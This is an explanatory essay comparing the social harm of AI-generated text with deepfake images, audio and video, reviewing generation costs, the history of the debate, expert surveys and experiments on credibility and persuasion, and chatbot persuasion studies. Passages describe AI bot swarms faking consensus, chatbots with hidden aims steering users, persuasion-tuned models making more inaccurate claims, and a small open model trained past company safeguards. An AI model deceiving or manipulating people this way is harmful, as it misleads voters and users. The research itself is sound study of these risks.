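# Fake text versus fake images and video: which does more damage

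## What is being compared, and what counts as disruption?

Generative AI is software that produces new writing, pictures, speech or footage on request. People use it to draft letters and illustrate reports, but also to forge news stories about events that never took place, photographs of politicians in handcuffs, and phone calls in a relative's voice. Since about 2018, researchers, officials and journalists have disagreed over which kind of forgery harms society most. Some fear video because viewers take it for a recording, while others fear text because one person can produce it in enormous quantities and the software can use it to hold a conversation. Still others doubt that either adds much to what people could already do by writing lies themselves or reusing old photographs.

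A *medium* is the form a message takes: text, image, audio or video. *Synthetic text* is writing that a language model produced, whether its content is true or false. A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that shows a person or event falsely. A *cheapfake* is a misleading picture or clip made without AI. Paris and Donovan coined "cheap fake" in 2019, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, for manipulations that need only ordinary software or none at all. Examples include editing a photo in Photoshop, using a lookalike, slowing footage, and relabelling a clip of one event as another. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry describes a much-shared video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk.

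Under these definitions, every deepfake is false, but most synthetic text is probably harmless office prose, so the number of AI-written pages can't be compared with the number of deepfakes as a measure of deception. European law also treats the two differently. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that "deepfake" in the Act covers image, audio and video but not text. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish deepfakes have had to label them. They must label synthetic text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, and they are exempt if a competent person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it.

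Cloned voices belong with video in this comparison because both imitate recordings. A written report that the mayor took a bribe is only as good as the reporter. A recording of the mayor asking for the bribe seems to make the reporter unnecessary, and a forger who clones the mayor's voice exploits exactly that. (Cloned voices do share one thing with text, which is that they can answer back.)

Forgers mix media freely. Peter Carlyon, a defence analyst, described a typical case in RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023). Somebody took footage of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un speaking in 2020 and added false captions in which he blamed Joe Biden for the war between Israel and Hamas. The footage lent authority to the false text. Ferrara (2026) argues that studying "deepfakes" one at a time misses a larger change, since the same tools now supply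 the content, the identities and the social interaction around them together. That seems right about where things are heading. It also means that any division of the damage between text and video will be partly arbitrary, and that the cleanest comparisons come from cases where one medium carried the deception.

### What the generators produce, and what an item costs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a fragment averaging about three quarters of an English word. Given some opening words, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Further training enables it to follow instructions and converse. An operator can have it write one complaint in five hundred different voices. OpenAI's list prices in autumn 2026 ran from $0.50 per million tokens of output for the cheapest model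 in its GPT-6 family to $50 for the strongest. A 300-word post is about 400 tokens, so generating one costs between a fiftieth of a cent and two cents.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with descriptions. Many start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture matching the request remains. Video generators do something similar across a sequence of frames, so that a face stays consistent as it moves. Users can often supply a photograph of a real person as the starting point, which turns a general-purpose tool into a deepfake tool. Google charges roughly three to seven cents for an image about a thousand pixels square, ten cents for a second of video at 720p (ordinary high definition), and $20 per million tokens of speech, or three cents a minute.

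| Item | Approximate cost | Number that $100 buys |
|---|---|---|
| 300-word post, cheapest GPT-6 model | $0.0002 | 500,000 |
| 300-word post, strongest GPT-6 model | $0.02 | 5,000 |
| One minute of synthetic speech | $0.03 | 3,300 |
| One image | $0.03 to $0.07 | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| 30-second video clip | $3 | 33 |

The text figures leave out the prompt and any reasoning the model does before it answers, which can multiply the cost several times. Even so, the clip costs at least a hundred times as much as the post in most comparisons, and up to 15,000 times as much. Three dollars matters little to a fraudster who needs one convincing clip, but it limits anyone who wants a different clip for each of a million people. Operators can also avoid buying from companies that forbid deception by running a model on their own hardware, which, as the technology publisher O'Reilly points out, leaves no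 watermark and no log.

### How the dispute began

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes". In late 2017 he began posting pornographic videos in which software had put celebrities' faces on the performers' bodies, as the journalist who first reported the story in depth recalled in VICE's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*. By mid-January 2018 other Reddit users had packaged the method into FakeApp, a program that took little skill to use.

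Commentators soon moved on from the women in the videos to heads of state. NPR (2018) reported an argument that became standard. Written lies had already produced PizzaGate, the false story that senior Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria, which ended with a man firing a rifle inside the restaurant, so a fake video of a president speaking might do even more harm. The argument assumes that fake video has the same kind of effect as false text, only stronger. PizzaGate fits that assumption poorly, since the story did its damage without any fake video.

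Worry about fake text began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed misuses that the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI said the public would have to become more sceptical of text, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. But the model was unreliable. OpenAI reported that getting a decent sample took a few tries, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. The company released the full version in November 2019, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was little reassurance about later models, because OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely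 as the output became more coherent.

The following year, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that text generators could be a greater challenge to an informed citizenry than deepfake videos, because people share so much text on messaging apps and social media. They added that readers in their research could spot factual and grammatical errors in machine-written stories and still judge the stories authentic.

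Renée DiResta's *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (2020) makes the fuller case for worrying about text. DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, studied influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In one of her examples, Russian military intelligence invented a freelance journalist, "Alice Donovan", who pitched articles to the American website CounterPunch for 18 months. The agents behind Donovan had so much to write that they got sloppy and plagiarised, and the copied passages helped editors and researchers uncover a network of invented reporters. Repeated phrases exposed other operations.

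A text generator removes both clues, since it supplies fresh wording every time, and it also removes most of the wage bill. DiResta cites an estimate that China's "50-cent party", commenters nicknamed for their supposed pay per post, posted 450 million comments a year by 2016. At 50 words a comment, the cheapest GPT-6 model could now write that many for about $15,000. Volume and stealth reinforce each other, because even ten thousand forged comments under news stories are unremarkable and so attract less scrutiny than one faked speech by a president.

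DiResta's own evidence weakens this argument. Very few of the Russian network's articles reached a mass audience, so a shortage of prose can't have been the only thing holding the operation back. DiResta answers that popularity is not the only aim, and that an operation also succeeds if it makes a fringe view look like the majority's or leaves people unsure who is real.

### Three positions

Those who rank video as the most damaging argue that recordings have a special standing as evidence. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, called deepfakes "a threat to democracy" in 2023, and much official concern has been similar. Part of the argument is that fakes can affect even people who are never fooled by them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron with the idea of a liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty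 person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. The dividend is largest with recordings because genuine ones used to settle arguments.

The argument that fake text does more damage has changed since 2020. Its current advocates worry less about floods of articles than about software agents that keep up a persona for months. "How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy", published in *Science* in January 2026, set out this version. Marcus, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, explains that the agents pick up a community's slang, build credibility, test variations on the audience and keep what works. The harm would be a false consensus. Crowds are informative only when their members think independently, and one operator speaking through thousands of personas removes that independence while still looking like a crowd.

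Sceptics have doubted the threat for nearly as long. Paris and Donovan concluded in 2019 that deepfakes were no new threat to democracy. In the same year Camille François, who analysed Russian disinformation at the firm Graphika, said in Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* that well-funded campaigns avoid fabrication because it is inefficient. They steal or repurpose existing divisive material instead. To deny a chemical attack, for example, a propagandist can post a photograph of the same place from before the attack. Forensic software will not flag the photograph, because it is unaltered. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the risks of language model deepfakes to democracy* extends the doubt to text. It argues that distribution is the bottleneck, because fake accounts are expensive to maintain and well-known influencers already spread most of the misleading content.

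Some of the sceptics' reasons are out of date. Carlyon's evidence in 2023 included a deepfake of Tom Cruise that took months of training, costly processors and a skilled impersonator. Generic footage can now be made for ten cents a second, so that point no longer applies to it. The other half of the argument does not depend on price. If a real photograph with a false caption is enough to mislead people, cheaper deepfakes only lower the price of something that was already nearly free.

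The three camps could all be right, because they address different questions. The first considers how strongly one fake affects one viewer, the second how many fakes there can be, and the sceptics how much of the disruption would have happened anyway.

### What experts think

Between July 2025 and March 2026, Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked specialists with recent work on AI-driven disinformation to rate how threatening each medium is for spreading disinformation, on a scale from 1 to 7 (*Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, 2026). Video averaged 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57.

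The order changed with the subject. For politics, video again scored highest, at 6.31. For health, text scored highest, at 5.80, while the other media scored between 5.02 and 5.13. Loth and colleagues suggest that health misinformation spreads mostly in writing, as fabricated studies and bad advice. For finance, audio scored highest, at 5.65, which fits the attention voice-cloning fraud has received.

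I don't put much weight on the order. Loth and colleagues contacted 454 people, of whom 54 (11.9%) replied, and people already alarmed about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

The confidence intervals overlap for most comparisons, including those among all four media in the health ratings, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Nine in ten respondents worked in Europe or North America, and none worked in Africa or Latin America.

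The wording of one question may also have favoured video. When asked to pick up to three urgent risks, 78% of respondents chose "election interference via deepfake video". No other option mentioned elections, so respondents who worried about elections in general had one obvious choice. The nearest equivalent for text was "large-scale text spambots". More importantly, the survey recorded opinions about threat and did not measure harm. A specialist could give video a 7 without believing that any video had yet changed anything.

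### A yardstick

Four quantities matter when comparing the harm from fake text with the harm from fake images and video: how many people a fake reaches, how much harm it does per exposure, how much of that harm AI adds, and how hard the harm is to undo.

Estimates of harm per exposure should distinguish credibility from persuasion. *Credibility* is how far people accept that a message is genuine or that the event took place. *Persuasion* is how far the message changes what they think about an issue or person, or what they do. A viewer can accept that a clip is real and still vote as before. Experiments can measure both, and the International Panel on the Information Environment has pooled many such experiments in a meta-analysis.

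The *added effect* is the harm that occurs with a generator minus the harm that would have occurred with older methods. If *n* is the number of people reached and *h* the average harm to each, then

added effect = (*n* × *h* with AI) − (*n* × *h* without AI).

Suppose an influence operation uses a language model to put a weak written message in front of a million people and changes the mind of one in a thousand, or 1,000 people. A rival operation shows a strong deepfake to a thousand people and persuades one in ten, or 100 people. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the text persuades ten times as many people as the deepfake.

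Without AI, the first operation would hire trolls, people who post under false identities for pay or as part of an organised group, and would reach 950,000 readers with an equally weak message. The second would reuse an old clip with a false caption, which would persuade one viewer in fifty.

| | Persuaded with AI | Persuaded without AI | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
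| Video | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The written message has lost 95% of its apparent effect, and the video is now ahead. But this result depends on how many people the trolls would have reached. If they would have reached only 200,000, the added effect of the text would be 800, and the text would be ahead again. An accurate figure for persuasion therefore does not settle the dispute, because the answer also depends heavily on an estimate of what would have happened without the fake text.

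Counting viewers is a tolerable way to measure the harm done by propaganda, but a poor way to measure other harms. When a teenager passes a sexual deepfake of a classmate around a school, it harms the classmate even if every viewer knows it is fake. In fraud, a million people may delete a message with almost no harm done while one person loses her savings. There is also no agreed way to weigh changed votes against stolen money or humiliation, so a ranking within one kind of harm is much more reliable than a ranking across all of them.

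The ranking can change again when we consider whether the harm can be undone. Someone who believed a false story may forget it or change their mind after a correction. A company that wired money to a fraudster may recover some of it if it acts within hours. But nobody can remove every copy of a fake intimate image, so one that reached thirty people may still be doing damage years after people have forgotten a false story that reached a million.

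## Is a false claim more convincing as a video than as text?

Researchers can measure the harm from a single exposure more directly than any other part of this comparison. They show the same message to some people as a video and to others as text, then ask everyone the same questions. Genuine footage makes people somewhat more likely than a transcript does to believe that an event took place, but it changes their opinions only a little more. Results for fabricated scandals conflict. One large American experiment found that video, audio and text deceived people about equally often, while another found that fake videos damaged a politician's reputation and fake text did not.

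### Believing a message and agreeing with it

People can believe a video is real without being persuaded by it, and they can be persuaded by a video they suspect is fake. Suppose two people watch a clip in which a senator calls for free public college. One may be certain that the senator gave the speech but think the idea is foolish. The other may suspect the clip is fake but still warm to the idea because it fits what they already believed. The usual warning that deepfakes will change minds because video looks real doesn't account for this difference.

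Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, designed two experiments around the distinction. They expected video mainly to make messages more credible, because people tend to believe information that is easy to process, and watching may be easier than reading. They recruited 7,609 Americans in spring 2021. In the first experiment, they assigned each of 4,266 people four of 48 professionally made political adverts on subjects such as climate change, health care and the minimum wage. In the second, they assigned each of 3,343 people three of 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned the person to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the visuals, or see nothing.

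People who had watched or read a message rated, from 1 to 5, how sure they were that the speaker had really made the claim. Everyone, including those who had seen no message, rated how much they agreed with the claim itself. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A difference of 0.26 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a difference of 0.08 to about the 53rd.

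| Comparison | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video over transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim, video over transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share, video over transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video over transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the claim, transcript over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

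Video's advantage over text in belief was roughly three times its advantage in agreement. Across all 72 clips, the largest advantage in agreement was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. The statistical model pulls the estimates for single clips towards the average, though, so the raw results probably varied more. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference.

Reading the transcript shifted agreement compared with seeing nothing, and watching the clip shifted it by about as much again. Adding the two shifts together, video moved agreement by about 0.15 for the adverts and 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips, roughly twice as much as text did. Clips cost so much more to generate than posts that a propagandist on a fixed budget would get far more persuasion from text, if readers are as easy to find as viewers.

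A transcript is a dull way to present an argument, and Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a proper article might persuade better. If so, their figures overstate video's advantage over text. The bigger limitation here is that every clip was genuine, so viewers who believed that Bernie Sanders had made a speech were correct, and readers who doubted the transcript were too suspicious. The results therefore don't show that forged footage has the same advantage.

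### Fabricated scandals

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, so the fakes were good by the standards of the time. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some participants' feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a video, an audio recording, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds included an ordinary attack advert or nothing extra.

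The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, published by WashU, Lucas's university. Opinions of Warren fell slightly further after the video than after the audio or text, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The video also did not hurt Warren significantly more than the attack advert did.

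This is hard to reconcile with the results for genuine clips. If the video of Warren had been 0.26 standard deviations more credible than text, it would have deceived about 52% of viewers. If the six groups were similar in size, each had about 950 people, enough to make a ten-point gap obvious.

One possible reason is that the written version looked like a news story. Readers of a transcript have to trust whoever typed it, while a news story also borrows the authority of the press. Another is that the deepfake gained credibility by looking like a recording but lost it by looking slightly wrong. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), which compares real and synthetic videos of the same message, offers some support for this second explanation. Participants gave the real video an average credibility rating of 6.18 and the version with synthetic pictures and narration 5.64. That gap is about half a standard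 deviation, larger than the whole advantage that genuine clips had over transcripts in the 2021 study. The two studies used different messages and scales, so the comparison is rough, but a fake that is only a little unconvincing could plausibly lose all the credibility that video adds.

The best evidence that fake videos do more damage than fake text is Dan (2025), *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, an experiment with 2,085 participants. Dan used several fabricated messages suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos substantially damaged people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and their willingness to vote for him or her, but the text-only fakes did not. Because Dan varied the scandal, this result is less likely to be due to one unusually effective script than it would be in an experiment with a single story.

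Dan's result counts against the view that the medium hardly matters, but it doesn't show that AI made things worse. In this experiment, videos made with traditional editing did as much damage per viewer as deepfakes, so any added harm from AI would have to come from letting more people make such videos, or make them faster.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment with mixed results. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could. They then presented 443 people with two invented stories about Irish politicians in various formats. Six per cent of those who read a story as text later claimed to remember the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a higher-quality deepfake that the student had made with a paid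 service.

Voting intentions did not follow the same order. The paid deepfake of Simon Harris reduced people's desire to vote for him by 23%, and an audio recording reduced it by 31%. The deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. The 443 participants were divided among two stories and several formats, so each figure probably rests on fewer than a hundred people, and the true rate of false memories for the best deepfake could plausibly be nearer 15% or 35%. The sharp difference between the two politicians also suggests that results from studies with only one target, including the Warren experiment, may not apply to other politicians.

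A fake video can lower people's opinion of a politician even when they doubt that it is real. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw the same politician deliver the same false message in a deepfake, in a crudely edited cheapfake, or in real footage with a false context. Participants rated the deepfake and the cheapfake low on credibility, but both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their view of the politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that deepfakes damaged reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake, in a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol.

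Counting the people who believe a fake therefore misses some of the harm to its victims. This harm may not be specific to video, because neither experiment compared the deepfake with a written version. A reader who dismisses a written accusation may also think a little less of the accused, so a sceptic could reasonably attribute both results to the already known effect of innuendo.

### Real footage with a false story, and pictures beside headlines

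In December 2023, Hameleers and van der Meer (*Beyond textual disinformation*, 2026) showed 982 American adults mocked-up news articles containing two false stories. One article blamed a missile strike for the 2014 disappearance of the Malaysian airliner MH370. The other announced a peace deal between Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Some participants saw only text, others saw the article with an AI-generated still image, and others saw it with real video that was miscaptioned and taken out of context.

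Hameleers and van der Meer found that the medium made no difference to the credibility of the MH370 story. People found the Ukraine story more credible as a video than as text or an AI image, and they were more willing to engage with the video than with the text. The medium didn't affect people's emotions for either story, which fits poorly with the idea that pictures work mainly by stirring feelings.

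The availability of footage may explain the difference. Cameras follow both presidents constantly, so a forger can easily find a clip that fits an invented peace deal. Nobody filmed the end of MH370, and viewers may well know that. A video generator could in principle produce footage of an event that no camera recorded, which older methods cannot do. The experiment provides only weak evidence about whether such footage would convince viewers, because its AI material was still images from 2023, which did not make the MH370 story more believable than text did.

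Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, studied what makes a still image help a false story seem believable. They showed 212 Americans 40 headlines with pictures. Half were true headlines with news photographs, and half were false headlines that the researchers wrote to match images generated by Midjourney. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each picture looked and how much evidence it gave for the headline, and then how much they believed the headline.

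Each extra point of realism in an image was associated with 0.36 more points of belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 more. An image that looked three points more realistic was associated with about one more point of belief, which exceeds the gap between average belief in true headlines (4.81) and false ones (4.14). Belief did not vary with how surprising the image was.

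To make a false claim convincing, an image must look real and also support that specific claim. A flawless picture of a flooded street looks real but does little to show that a particular dam has burst. Image generators help a forger with both, because the forger can ask for the exact scene the headline describes instead of searching an archive for something close.

The experiment has limits as evidence about media. The same people rated both the pictures and the headlines, so the link could partly arise because people inclined to believe a story find its picture more realistic. Nobody judged the false headlines without pictures before learning that they were false, so Guo and colleagues can't say how much a picture adds to text alone, only that a good picture goes with more belief than a bad one. They also avoided politics and health, and used stories about animals, accidents, disasters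 and strange phenomena, on which people seldom have firm opinions.

Another group of 150 people rated the headlines without first examining the pictures, and believed the false ones slightly more, at 4.41. Asking participants to inspect an image may make them more skeptical. If so, experiments that draw attention to the image will understate its effect on someone scrolling past.

### The meta-analysis that puts text first

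In 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, published a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation, which comb
ines the numerical results of many studies to estimate an overall effect. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications and 33,801 participants. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026), Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, draw the strong conclusion from this meta-analysis that the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI is text, and that the "obsession with deepfakes" misses it. The specialists who ranked these risks for Loth and colleagues put them in nearly the opposite order.

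This conclusion rests on two trends. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), people in more recent studies find AI-generated text more accurate and credible than people in earlier studies did, while scepticism towards visual misinformation has grown. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that people now often rate false machine-written text as more believable than truthful information.

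One trend compares new studies of text with old ones, and the other does the same for images and video, so neither shows whether text or video is more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average credibility of fake text had risen from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale while that of deepfakes had fallen from 6 to 5. Both trends would be as the panel describes, but deepfakes would still be more credible. The finding that false text can beat true text doesn't show which medium is more convincing either, because it compares two pieces of writing.

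Trends across studies are also unreliable. Researchers in 2025 chose different topics, asked different questions and recruited different people than researchers in 2019, rather than repeating the earlier experiments with a newer generator. Any of these differences can look like a change in the public. The number of effects is small, too. If the 60 effects divided evenly between text and visuals and between older and newer studies, each of the four groups would have 15 effects from about six publications, and the panel's findings on corrections and labels rely on the same 60.

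Comparisons within a single experiment avoid these problems because participants are randomly assigned to a medium and everything else stays the same. People did not find the written version more credible than the video in any of these experiments. Video was more credible than text in the 2021 experiments with genuine clips and in the Ukraine story, and it produced more false memories in Ireland. The two were level in the Warren experiment and the MH370 story.

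Another problem is that the panel's trends concern how accurate and believable people find the material, while the conclusion concerns "persuasive risk". In the 2021 experiments, a sizeable difference in credibility came with a small difference in persuasion.

Even if scepticism about deepfakes is growing, it may give little protection. Valenzuela and Herasimenka attribute it partly to ridiculous images such as hands with seven fingers and "Shrimp Jesus". Those images teach people to recognise bad fakes, but not necessarily convincing ones. In March 2026, a former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, the example that opens Valenzuela and Herasimenka's article.

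The panel may nonetheless be right that text is the larger danger, for reasons that the meta-analysis does not test. The article also argues that text is cheap to produce, easy to tailor and increasingly part of search engines and messaging, and that chatbots persuade better than the fixed passages used in most experiments. These arguments concern reach and conversation, so they would hold even if a single video were far more convincing than a single page. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, under controlled conditions, and that the generators change faster than researchers can publish.

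### Would better video change the result?

One objection to the older experiments is that they tested poor deepfakes. The deepfakes of Warren, for example, date from 2020. Quality may matter, since the Irish student's paid deepfake produced more false memories than his free ones, and greater realism in images was associated with more belief in false headlines.

The newest experiment with AI video suggests the opposite about persuasion. International relations researchers often ask people to react to a written scenario, such as a foreign crisis, and have wondered whether AI-generated video would make these scenarios more immersive. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a preregistered test, in which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results. They presented a scenario as an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a long text without images, or a short written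 summary.

The video provoked neither the strongest emotions nor the largest shifts in policy preferences, though the researchers had expected it to do both. Its effects were indistinguishable from those of plain long text and marginally weaker than those of text with images. All three long versions did better than the short summary on every measure except attentiveness. How much people learned about the situation seems to have mattered more than whether they watched a video or read text.

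*Let's Get Reel* therefore weakens the claim that better pictures automatically change more minds. It provides much less evidence about fraud and forgery, because it was designed to make a scenario vivid, and a vivid scenario can work even if nobody mistakes it for a recording. The most recent credibility figures come from *Is Seeing Believing?*, where fully synthetic video was still less believable than real video.

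The 2021 experiments used genuine clips, which no deepfake can surpass in realism. Their results therefore show roughly what a technically perfect deepfake of the same material would achieve. The clips moved agreement by only 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations more than a transcript did. Improvements in realism alone should not make video in political advertising much more persuasive than that.

But this ceiling applies to messages that argue for a policy. A case for free college persuades through its argument, so it hardly matters whether Sanders really gave the speech. In a bribery scandal, a viewer who thinks the politician never took the money has much less reason to turn against her, though still some if the experiments with disbelieved deepfakes are right. A gain in credibility should therefore change attitudes more for scandals, and Dan's videos, which did harm where text did none, are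 consistent with that. Better deepfakes could make character assassination considerably more effective, even if they add little to campaigns about the minimum wage.

Barari and colleagues varied the content of their deepfakes and found that people recognised the video as fake more often when the event was more sensational. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means that a fake scandal large enough to end a career is also harder to pass off as real.

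### Does video win by getting noticed?

All of these experiments showed the message to people who had agreed to take part, and most made them pay attention to it. Wittenberg and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a check of whether they had watched and listened to a test clip. Outside a survey, people scroll past most of what they see. If they stop for videos more often than for text, video could do more harm in total even if both have the same effect on each person who pays attention.

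This effect could easily outweigh the differences in persuasion. For the political adverts, video moved agreement by about 0.15 standard deviations and text by 0.07. If, to use invented figures, one person in five stopped to watch the video and one in ten stopped to read the text, the average effect across everyone who came across them would be 0.03 for video and 0.007 for text. The video's advantage would grow from about two to one to more than four to one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness per exposure.

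In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, Wittenberg examined in two ways whether political video attracts more attention than text. In a large set of political Facebook posts from a five-year period, videos tended to attract more interest than text-based news articles. But when participants in a controlled experiment chose what political material to view and share, they showed no consistent preference for video. The Facebook result is closer to real life, but it can't isolate the effect of the medium, because publishers may film their most exciting stories and Facebook's ranking determines what people see.

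The thesis also includes a study that questioned people twice. Video and text both changed opinions immediately, and both effects were still visible several days later.

In *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, Ciccarone (2025) studies how short attention affects persuasion. Ciccarone separated the pictures from the words in real coverage of one immigration event by the conservative channel Fox News and the liberal channel MSNBC. A synthetic voice read the scripts so that the presenters' delivery would not affect the result. Participants saw a clip of about 30 seconds or about two minutes, with either channel's pictures and either channel's words. Because the words were spoken, the experiment compares pictures with words within a video, rather than video with written text.

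At both clip lengths, Fox's pictures made the broadcast seem more Republican, by 0.2 standard deviations, and increased fear, anger and disgust. In the short clips, they also made people less likely to donate to a pro-immigrant charity, an effect that appeared mainly among Republicans. The pictures did not change opinions on immigration policy at either length. Fox's words made those opinions more hostile to immigration, but only in the two-minute clips and mainly among Democrats.

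This complicates the attention objection. Someone who watches a few seconds of a video may well get angry and may act on that anger immediately, for example by withholding money, but those few seconds don't change their view of the policy. A forger who wants an immediate reaction has good reason to prefer pictures, while one who wants to change what people think about an issue needs words and enough time for the audience to take them in. Video can include both, but a longer clip loses some of the advantage of being quick.

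Newer work has only partly answered the objection about attention, and has done even less to answer the one about crude deepfakes. None of these experiments compared a video of a fabricated scandal, made with a 2026 generator, with a well-written news story about the same scandal in a feed where people could ignore both. Until someone runs that test with several politicians and scandals, the advantage Dan found for fake video is the result most likely to grow, because it concerns claims for which seeming real matters most.

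## What changes when the text can answer back?

In the experiments described so far, nobody could argue with the message. A language model can write each message after reading the last reply, and current chatbots are better at changing minds this way than debating champions are. Most of the change fades within months, though, and few people outside an experiment choose to debate policy with a chatbot. The chatbots people already ask for advice are more worrying, because one with a hidden aim can steer what they choose.

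### Why conversation persuades

A chatbot can ask a reader what she thinks and adapt its argument to her answer, while a leaflet has to use the same text for everyone. If she opposes a higher minimum wage because her brother's café barely breaks even, the chatbot can drop its argument about fairness and discuss small firms instead. If she doubts a figure, it can supply others.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more persuasive a conversation is than a written message. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the message moved opinion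 by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. With GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52% more persuasive than the message.

Some of that gain may come from the amount of argument rather than from answering back. Nine minutes of conversation probably contain far more argument than 200 words, and quantity seems to matter a great deal. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out personal experiences, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

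Methods that gave the model personal details, such as a participant's age, politics or stated reasons, helped much less, adding only 0.4 points on average. That counts against the common fear that AI propaganda will work by exploiting personal profiles. But every model could still react to whatever the participant typed, so the result doesn't show that responding to people is useless.

Accuracy fell somewhat as the models made more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But this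 is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The safeguards of large AI companies offer limited protection here. The researchers took a small, freely available model that can run on a laptop and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

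### Debaters, canvassers and real money

Hackenburg's team then compared newer models with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, received about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

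| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

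The AI's lead over the debaters came largely from speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. This advantage suits persuasion by text because people read much faster than they type.

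The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But the canvassers had to type to strangers, which is not how most of them learned to raise money, and the stakes were low because participants had only £1 to give.

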